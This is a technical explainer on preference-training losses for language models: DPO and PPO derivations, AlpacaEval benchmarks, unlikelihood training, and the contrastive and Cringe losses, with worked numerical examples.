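# Training language models to penalise dispreferred continuations, compared with DPO, PPO and binary losses

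## Language models, preference data and the two standard methods

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes by repeatedly picking a piece according to those probabilities. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. Most of this adjustment raises the probability of good answers, but some of it lowers the probability of answers that somebody has marked as bad, or as worse than another answer to the same question. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small, and since 2019 researchers have proposed several that lower probabilities in this way.

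Researchers usually compare their results with two standard methods. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes answers, a separate network scores them, and training shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dates from 2023 and trains the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without the scoring network. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

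### From logits to the probability of a response

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

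π_θ(i | x, y_<t) = exp(s[i]) / Σ_j exp(s[j])

Here s[i] is the logit of token i, y_<t is the part of the response before position t, and θ represents the network's adjustable weights. The model being trained, π_θ, is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-token vocabulary into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit is cut from 2 to 0, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The other two tokens gain the probability that the first one loses, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Lowering the probability of one token always raises that of others, and much of the research on negative training concerns which others rise.

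The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. Each further token adds a negative number or zero, so long responses have low log-probabilities even when each token is quite likely. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −69. A single unlikely token can also lower the total substantially, since a token with probability 0.0001 contributes −9.2.

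Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is next-token training on demonstrations, which are prompts x paired with answers y worth imitating. It minimises −log π_θ(y|x). At each position, the gradient pushes the demonstrated token's logit up and every other logit down, with each of those others pushed down in proportion to its token's current probability. If the demonstration reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training pushes down both "Sydney", which is false, and "the", which could have begun "the city of Canberra", by the same rule. Nothing in the data marks "Sydney" as a mistake. Because the model trains only on continuations of good text, it also gets no correction for the bad text it would write on its own.

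Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example of why imitation falls short. If half of all people hold some misconception, a model should know about it but not assert it in half of its answers. More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, saw little or no gain from increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000.

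### Binary labels and pairwise labels

Binary feedback labels a single response as good or bad. For example, if a model answers "365" to the prompt "How many days are there in a leap year?", the annotator marks the answer as bad.

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers. For example, a model asked to explain inflation to a child produces "Prices slowly creep up, so the same coin buys fewer sweets" and "Inflation is a sustained rise in the general price level". The annotator picks the first, which makes it the preferred response, y_w, and the second the dispreferred response, y_l. Nothing in y_l is false, and it is dispreferred only because the annotator preferred y_w.

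Turning a preference pair into two binary labels is easy. To run a loss built for binary labels on pairwise data, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, labelled every preferred response positive and every dispreferred response negative. In the inflation example, this gives a correct textbook definition a negative label. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be right, or all wrong. The conversion therefore adds an absolute judgement that the annotator never made. It also discards the link between the two responses, so there is no way to detect that the model already ranks them correctly and could leave them alone.

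How much this matters depends on where the pairs come from. Xu and colleagues also built a dataset to discourage repetition, in which the dispreferred response always contained a repeated run of three tokens, so it was fair to label that response "bad". That label is much less reliable for human preferences over general instructions. Binary labels can mark two terrible answers to the same prompt as bad, whereas a preference pair records only which of the two is better.

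Many preference labels no longer come from people. According to Lambert, most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, labelled responses by which model wrote them. The preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the dispreferred ones came from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

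### The reward model and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pipeline in which PPO does its work, begins by turning the pairs into a score. A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r(x,y). Developers often start it from the SFT model and add a final layer that produces the number. To connect scores with choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which a response's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. For two responses this comes to

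p(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if its reward is higher by 3. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset. Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change them. DPO depends on this property.

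With the reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The constant β sets the price of moving.

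Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The danger appears even in small experiments. As Dubois and colleagues pushed the reward model's score higher in AlpacaFarm, the answers at first won more comparisons and then began to win fewer. This happened with human labels and with simulated labels that imitated human inconsistency, but not when a single, very consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues suspect that disagreement among annotators makes the reward model worse.

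A policy generates text by making discrete choices, so we cannot use ordinary differentiation to differentiate the reward through the sampled text. PPO uses trial and error instead. It samples responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward model, and subtracts β times the log-ratio. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of a response's tokens if the response did better than expected and lowers it if the response did worse, while clipping limits the size of each update. It then samples again from the updated policy, which makes it an on-policy method. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count the critic's extra computation and memory among PPO's drawbacks and list several successors that don't use one, such as GRPO and RLOO.

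With PPO, the annotators' dispreferred response y_l affects the policy only through the reward model it helps to train. Training instead lowers the probability of the policy's own samples that scored below expectation.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO uses the same objective and Bradley-Terry model but needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation by solving exactly for the policy that would be best if the reward were known.

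Fix a prompt x. The objective is the average, over responses from the policy π, of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)]

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability for y, inflated or deflated according to the reward. These reweighted values do not sum to one, so divide them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), known as the partition function. The result is a proper distribution:

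π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Because Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At β = 0.1, it gives the better one a probability of 0.99995. When β is low, a modest difference in reward is enough to put nearly all the probability on the better response.

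For real text the formula for π* is no use as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability of preference written purely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Replace the unknown π* with the trainable π_θ, ask for the weights that make the observed preferences most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

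L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Z(x) cancels only when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it stays in the formula when the data has a single response labelled good or bad.

The DPO loss takes a few lines of code and four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Write M for the policy's likelihood margin, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and M_ref for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss for a pair is then −log σ(β(M − M_ref)). The two models are identical when training starts, so every pair's loss begins at log 2, or about 0.69, whichever response is more likely. Each training step then pushes M up, with a weight that shrinks as M rises above M_ref.

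The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of y_w and y_l. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.47 if y_w gains 2 units of log-probability and y_l loses 3, and it is the same if y_w loses 5 and y_l loses 10. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

The equivalence with RLHF also holds only at the optimum and assumes that Bradley-Terry describes the annotators, so DPO and PPO may learn different policies from a finite dataset. DPO is normally off-policy, which means it trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models, and not on what the policy would write now. Lambert mentions this as one of the main reasons people give for why online reinforcement learning may have a higher ceiling. In *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert treats DPO as one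 of several interchangeable optimisers in a modern pipeline with many rounds of feedback.

### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval 2.0

Most direct comparisons between these methods and their alternatives use two related benchmarks, whose scores are hard to interpret without knowing which judge and opponent were used.

AlpacaFarm, from May 2023, simulates the whole preference-training process at low cost. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 examples into 10,000 demonstrations for SFT, 10,000 instructions for preference labels, 20,000 unlabelled instructions for methods such as PPO, and 2,000 for validation. Every method starts from the same model, LLaMA 7B after SFT. The trained model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's Davinci003, each answer 805 test instructions from five public collections. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which are OpenAI models with varying prompts, then picks the better answer.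 The win rate is the share of instructions on which the annotators prefer the trained model's answer.

These judges agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with it 66% of the time. Individual verdicts are therefore noisy, whether simulated or human. The simulated and human pipelines agreed much more closely on how the methods ranked. The rank correlation between their orderings was 0.98 across all systems, and 0.94 after leaving out models such as GPT-4 that the group had not trained itself. These results cover fairly simple, single-turn instructions and one 7-billion-parameter starting model.

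AlpacaEval 2.0 keeps the 805 instructions but now uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. By default, the judge in Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* software package gives a probability that the evaluated answer is better, rather than a yes-or-no vote, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The new baseline is far stronger. Alpaca 7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 demonstrations, wins 39% of the time in AlpacaFarm and under 3% in AlpacaEval 2.0. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. Because the baselines date from 2022 and 2023, both benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing training methods on the same small model.

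The designers did not adjust for answer length at first, because human annotators also favoured long answers. Developers then began to compete on the public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing only the prompt could easily shift the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Preference training is especially prone to this problem because it tends to lengthen answers. In AlpacaFarm, drawing 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward roughly doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570.

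Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this measure, the swing between concise and detailed prompting narrowed to a range of 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Naming varies between papers. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses "AlpacaEval2" for the length-controlled version alone, while other papers report both raw and length-controlled win rates.

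The correction leaves the judge's other biases in place, such as those towards lists and its own output. It also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length that prompts requested from one trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. This six-point range is reason for caution about gains of two or three points.

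## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of unwanted tokens

In 2019, language models tended to get stuck in loops when they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, gave a model the start of a Wikipedia passage about a song with lyrics in several languages. The model continued with "Spanish, Italian, Spanish, Italian" and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Across the test passages, 44% of four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

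One remedy is to change how the model picks words. Nucleus sampling draws the next word at random from the most probable ones, and beam blocking forbids any four-word sequence that has already appeared. Neither changes the probabilities that the model computes, so Welleck and colleagues changed the training instead. At each position t they drew up a set C_t of negative candidates, which are tokens that should not come next, and added a penalty for them to the usual next-token loss:

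L_t = −log π_θ(x_t | x_<t) − α · Σ_{c ∈ C_t} log(1 − π_θ(c | x_<t))

Here x_t is the actual next token in the training text, and x_<t is everything before it. For an unwanted token with probability p, the penalty −log(1 − p) is zero at p = 0, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

### Where the negative candidates come from

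In the token-level version, the candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. If the text reads "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", training penalises "The", "cat", "sat", "on" and "the". This takes almost no compute and needs no annotators. It also discourages common words, because they have usually appeared earlier in the passage. But the rule is crude, since many good sentences repeat a word, and training penalises "cat" here only because the author wrote something else.

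The token-level penalty also applies only to human-written text, so the model never has to continue its own repetitions during training. The sequence-level penalty applies to text the model generates, which makes this stage on-policy. The model reads 50 tokens of real text and generates 100 more by greedy decoding. Training then penalises each token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated sequence, except in the first occurrence. About half of the updates use this penalty, and the rest use the loss from the earlier training.

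Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising a random tenth of the generated tokens. This still cut repetition on validation text from 43% to 25%, perhaps because so much of the generated text consisted of loops. Penalising the repeated tokens instead cut it to 13%. When they penalised a random 90% of the tokens, greedy decoding produced as much repetition as before.

### The gradient, and why the penalty fades

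To see what the penalty does to the logits, take a single unwanted token with probability p. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Under softmax, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the token's own logit rises, and at the rate −p·p_j as the logit of another token j rises. Multiplying these together gives the gradient of the penalty:

- for the unwanted token: p
- for any other token j: −p · p_j/(1 − p)

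Gradient descent lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to its probability p, and raises the other logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, if the unwanted token has probability 0.6 and the two other tokens have 0.3 and 0.1, a descent step changes their logits in proportion to −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15.

A more obvious way to make a token less likely is to reverse ordinary training and minimise log p, which is called gradient ascent because it increases the usual loss. The gradient of log p with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the unwanted token and −p_j for each of the others. In the same example, descent moves the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The unlikelihood step has the same direction but is always p/(1 − p) times as large, which here is 1.5 times.

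Because of that factor, the two losses behave very differently as training goes on. When the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.99, the unlikelihood loss pushes its logit down by 0.99, while minimising log p pushes it down by only 0.01. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the two values are swapped. The unlikelihood penalty therefore fades as the token becomes unlikely, whereas minimising log p pushes hardest on tokens that the model already almost never produces. It also never reaches a minimum, because log p has no lower bound. Despite its name, the "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper (Rafailov et al.) minimises log p.

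The danger is evident in machine unlearning, where developers try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient ascent ruined a model's general usefulness within tens of steps.

A penalty that vanishes as a token's probability approaches zero may leave the unwanted text easy to bring back. Yin and colleagues call such losses "token-saturating", and the unlikelihood loss fits their definition. They tested fourteen unlearning methods, many of them token-saturating, and found that fine-tuning on just twenty of the forgotten examples restored much of the rest. However, the fine-tuning also worked against the methods that keep penalising improbable tokens, so the vanishing penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

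During training, the likelihood term also acts at the same position and normally lowers the logit of every token except the correct one. When α = 1 and the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, the penalty outweighs this effect for tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted, so their logits rise whether or not they make sense there.

### Results on Wikipedia text

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They used the token-level penalty throughout the main training run of up to 150,000 updates, then ran the sequence-level stage for 1,500 updates. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were duplicates under greedy decoding and under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest total probability. It also gives perplexity, a measure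 of how poorly the model predicts real text. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
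| Human text | .006 | – | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the short sequence-level stage, which did not worsen perplexity on its own. The token-level penalty raises perplexity by a little over one point, as one would expect from a rule that lowers the probability of many reasonable words.

These gains are largest for greedy decoding and beam search. When Welleck and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a typical setting, the ordinary model's repetition rate was only 1.5%. The model with both penalties repeated too little, at 0.07%, well below the human rate.

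The method also reduced repetition in an existing model, GPT-2 medium. Sequence-level fine-tuning with the penalty cut repetition under greedy decoding from .506 to .042, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles cut it only to .460. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity more, from 20.75 to 15.82, compared with 18.49 with the penalty.

In the human evaluation, crowdworkers read a prompt with two continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model trained with both penalties to the likelihood-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons when both used beam search, the likelihood-only model's worst setting. When the likelihood-only model used nucleus sampling or beam blocking instead, the penalised model won 47 of 80 and 50 of 84 comparisons, and chance could explain either margin. Language-processing researchers preferred the penalised model more clearly, in 30 of 36 comparisons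 against nucleus sampling and 25 of 34 against beam blocking. The evidence that the new training works better than these decoding methods therefore comes mostly from 70 expert judgements. Crowdworkers still preferred the original human-written continuation to the penalised model's in 46 of 72 comparisons.

### Copying, overused words and contradictions in dialogue

The unlikelihood loss can penalise faults other than repetition. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to several such faults in dialogue models, giving each negative candidate its own weight. They started with a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit.

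The first experiments targeted copying and repetition. The model wrote a reply, and training penalised tokens in any sequence that had already appeared in the conversation or earlier in the same reply. The repetition penalty made the most difference on ELI5, a dataset of long answers to everyday questions. Repetition within an answer fell from .617 to .055, compared with .010 in human answers, and word overlap with human answers rose from .130 to .183. In 150 trials, human judges preferred the new answers by a statistically significant margin.

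Suppressing one fault could make another worse. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where the model converses with the help of an encyclopedia passage, penalising copying cut the copied share of a reply from 44% to 23% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both reduced copying to 31% and repetition to 0.9%.

To reduce overused words, Li and colleagues kept a running count of the words the model produced and penalised each in proportion to how far its frequency exceeded the human one. The most common words, which make up 40% of human usage, had made up 49% of the model's. A very high penalty weight (α = 1,000) brought this down to the human level, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and overlap with human replies fell from .199 to .174. Much of the probability taken from these words went to moderately common ones, which became more frequent than in human text. The rarest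 words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3% of the model's usage, compared with 10% of human usage.

The work on contradictions is the closest to preference training because its bad examples are whole, labelled sentences. Li and colleagues took sentence pairs from the Dialogue NLI dataset, which labels whether the second sentence contradicts the first. They used ordinary training on the consistent pairs and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of each contradicting sentence.

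One example begins with a speaker who loves watching baseball but does not like running. Before unlikelihood training, the model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradiction was slightly more likely. After training, the perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4. In tests comparing a contradiction with an unrelated but harmless sentence, the original model gave the harmless sentence the lower perplexity only 18% of the time, while the trained model did so 78% of the time. In full conversations, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

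These are large effects, but the test measures how the model ranks two prewritten sentences, not how often it contradicts itself when it writes freely. The training and test pairs also come from the same dataset. The penalty made some good sentences less likely too. In the two-sentence test, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for sentences that followed only indirectly from what the speaker had said.

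### Loops return with reasoning models

Welleck and colleagues blamed repetition mainly on likelihood training itself. Later researchers put more weight on the data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that a 2023 study linked repetition in models to repetition in their training text, and that looping later became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that randomly dropping the model's attention to repeated words during training greatly reduces repetition. The analysis behind that technique suggests that changes to the loss, such as the unlikelihood penalty, work for the same reason, which is that they penalise the repetitions in the training data.

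Severe loops then returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait...* suggests that these chains, which include backtracking and reflection, make it easy for a model to loop. The unlikelihood loss has been used against these loops too.

*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) applied unlikelihood training to Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were learning mathematics by self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a frozen copy of itself that can see the solution. After self-distillation, 7.55% of the smallest model's answers to competition problems ran on until they hit the length limit, often in a loop. To find negative examples, He and colleagues searched the original model's answers for segments that occurred at least three times. Training then penalised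 the third occurrence, with all the preceding text left in place, so that the model would learn to avoid the loop rather than the words themselves.

Adding this penalty alone cut the share of answers that hit the limit to 2.92%. Accuracy only rose from 22.99% to 23.66%, so most of the answers that no longer looped were presumably still wrong. He and colleagues also added a loss that taught the model when to stop and when to continue. With both, accuracy rose to 27.82%, but 4.77% of answers hit the limit. These figures improved to 28.38% and 3.50% when they took the loops from a model that had already been through self-distillation, because those loops were closer to the failures they wanted to fix.

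### Penalising wrong solutions

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) applied the unlikelihood loss to entire failed solutions and ordinary training to correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on two arithmetic puzzles, Countdown and Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The penalty helped in 30 of 36 comparisons, usually by less than four percentage points and once by seven. Better data helped far more. On Countdown, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions with ones from classical search algorithms raised its success rate from 32.5% to 56.1%, and adding the penalty raised it by one more point.

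Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, penalised 50,000 wrong solutions chosen because the model found them especially likely, hoping to free up probability for other approaches that later reinforcement learning could explore. They also trained the model on correct solutions it found unlikely, which accounted for nearly all of the gain. This training alone raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.2% to 26.2%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.6%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it, but for a 7-billion-parameter model the two versions tied.

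Both studies gave the penalty a very small weight, α. Ni and colleagues tried values from 0.001 down to 0.000001, and Mu and colleagues settled on 0.0001. In one of their tests, tripling that weight cut accuracy from 35.4% to 26.7%.

Mu and colleagues attribute this to the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99 and which they argue makes the gradients on the other tokens explode. But the gradients on the logits don't explode, because the factor multiplies the probabilities of those other tokens, which sum to only 0.01. The total upward push on their logits is therefore 0.99.

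A simpler reason to keep the penalty's weight low is that wrong solutions consist largely of harmless tokens that also appear in correct ones. If a correct token already has probability 0.99, ordinary training pushes it up with a strength of 0.01, while an equally weighted penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. Ni and colleagues calculate that if an opening appears equally often in correct and failed solutions, and the ordinary loss has weight 1 − α and the penalty weight α, the opening's probability settles at 1 − α. It therefore stays close to 1 when α is 0.0001, but falls to one half when α is 0.5.

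The penalty's effect also depends on whether p is the probability of a token or of the whole response. Mu and colleagues penalise each token separately, while Ni and colleagues penalise the whole solution, using the loss −log(1 − π_θ(y|x)). A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.00003. The whole-solution penalty has almost no effect here, while the token-by-token penalty pushes down each token's logit with a gradient of 0.9.

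Some papers change the loss so that it has less effect on tokens to which the model assigns a high probability p. *RIFT* (2026) replaces the logarithm for negative samples with a linear function, which for a single token gives a gradient of size p(1 − p) on the logit. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) passes the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into 1/(2 − p). The gradient on the logit then peaks at 0.125 when p is about two thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This protects punctuation and other routine tokens, but it also protects high-probability mistakes, where the original loss has its largest gradient.

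Pei and colleagues therefore also prompt a frozen copy of the model to reason carelessly, and penalise only the tokens that this prompt makes more likely. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their loss also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without this term, training of the 4-billion-parameter model became unstable and broke down after about 120 steps, even though the penalty was bounded.

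## The Cringe loss: setting an unwanted token against a likely alternative

The unlikelihood penalty lowers the probability of an unwanted token without specifying which token should replace it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected to this in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. They divided the vocabulary at each position into the correct next token, negative tokens that training should suppress, and irrelevant tokens, which are all the rest. The unlikelihood penalty raises the probabilities of the irrelevant tokens, which ordinary next-token training lowers.

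They also found a less obvious fault: when there are several negative candidates, the penalty on one raises the logits of all other tokens, including the other candidates. Suppose two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The first token's penalty raises the second token's logit by 0.3, while the second token's own penalty lowers it by only 0.2. The second token therefore becomes more likely, although training is supposed to suppress it.

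*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a version of the penalty without this second fault, for a model that translates sentences into a formal language. It applies a single penalty, −log(1 − m), where m is the total probability of all the rejected tokens. In the example, this lowers the two logits by 0.6 and 0.2. The logits of the remaining tokens still rise by 0.8 in total, so the original objection still applies.

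The objection matters more when the data doesn't include the correct next token. In a Wikipedia passage that token is known, so the ordinary loss counteracts the push on irrelevant tokens. But a reply that an annotator has marked as bad comes with no correct tokens, so the penalty acts alone. The sequence-level unlikelihood stage also lacks correct tokens, because it penalises text the model has just generated. When Jiang and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small at the learning rate they used for the other methods, some continuations broke down into strings such as "blind blind blind" and "chin chin chin". They had to cut the rate to a tenth to prevent this, which left more ordinary repetition.

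### Contrastive token learning

Jiang and colleagues proposed a loss that compares the negative tokens directly with the correct one:

L_CT = log(1 + Σ_{c ∈ S_t} exp(s[c] − s[x_t]))

Here s[x_t] is the logit of the correct next token, and S_t contains the preceding 60 tokens, except any that match the correct one. The loss is close to zero when the correct token's logit is far above the logits of the tokens in S_t. All other tokens are absent from the formula, so their logits have a gradient of exactly zero. Jiang and colleagues added this loss to the ordinary loss.

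The experiment used GPT-2 small with Wikipedia text and greedy decoding. After ordinary fine-tuning, 50.9% of four-token sequences in the model's continuations were duplicates. The token-level unlikelihood penalty reduced this to 33.9%, both unlikelihood stages together to 14.4%, and the contrastive loss to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text. Part of the gap between the last two methods comes from the low learning rate that the sequence-level unlikelihood stage needed.

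Perplexity worsened only slightly on passages of 512 tokens, from 18.0 to 18.7, but rose from 26.0 to 64.0 on passages of 50 tokens, compared with 27.4 for unlikelihood training. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations, after removing pairs in which either text was very repetitive. The judges preferred the contrastive model in 48% of cases and the unlikelihood model in 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main benefit was therefore fewer repetitive loops, with no clear improvement in other text.

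The loss needs a correct token to compare against. One is easy to provide when the negative tokens are repetitions in a human-written passage, but not when someone marks a chatbot's whole reply as offensive, because nobody has written what the chatbot should have said instead. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) saw no easy way to adapt the method to text with general good-or-bad labels.

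### How the Cringe loss chooses a stand-in

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, solved this by taking the missing token from the model's own predictions. The name is short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". Good responses receive ordinary next-token training. For each token of a bad response, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the response up to that point, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
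2. Leave out the unwanted token and take the k highest logits among the rest. Adolphs and colleagues used k = 5.
3. Apply softmax to these k logits and draw one token at random according to the resulting probabilities. This token is the stand-in for the correct one.
4. Compute the loss log(1 + exp(s_neg − s_pos)), where s_neg is the logit of the unwanted token and s_pos is the logit of the stand-in.

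The Cringe loss is the contrastive loss above with a single negative token and a sampled positive one. A weight α sets its strength relative to the ordinary loss. Adolphs and colleagues varied α between 0.5 and 5.

The gradient of the loss is σ(s_neg − s_pos) for the unwanted token's logit, −σ(s_neg − s_pos) for the stand-in's, and zero for every other logit. Both nonzero gradients have a magnitude of 0.5 when the two logits are equal. The magnitude falls to 0.05 when the unwanted token's logit is 3 below the stand-in's, and to 0.007 when it is 5 below.

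For example, suppose an annotator has marked the reply "You are so stupid" as bad, and training has reached the last word. The vocabulary has five tokens and k is 3. Apart from "stupid", the tokens with the highest logits are "right" (2), "kind" (1) and "funny" (0). Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose "right" is sampled. The logit of "stupid" is 3, so the loss is log(1 + e), or 1.31, and the gradient has magnitude 0.73 for each of the two logits. A descent step of size 1 lowers the logit of "stupid" from 3 to 2.27 and raises that of "right" from 2 to 2.73. This reduces the loss for the pair to 0.49 and the gradient magnitude to 0.39. The table compares the result with an unlikelihood step of the same size.

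| Token | Logit | Probability before | After a Cringe step | After an unlikelihood step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 3 | 64.1% | 33.5% | 40.4% |
| right | 2 | 23.6% | 53.2% | 43.0% |
| kind | 1 | 8.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% |
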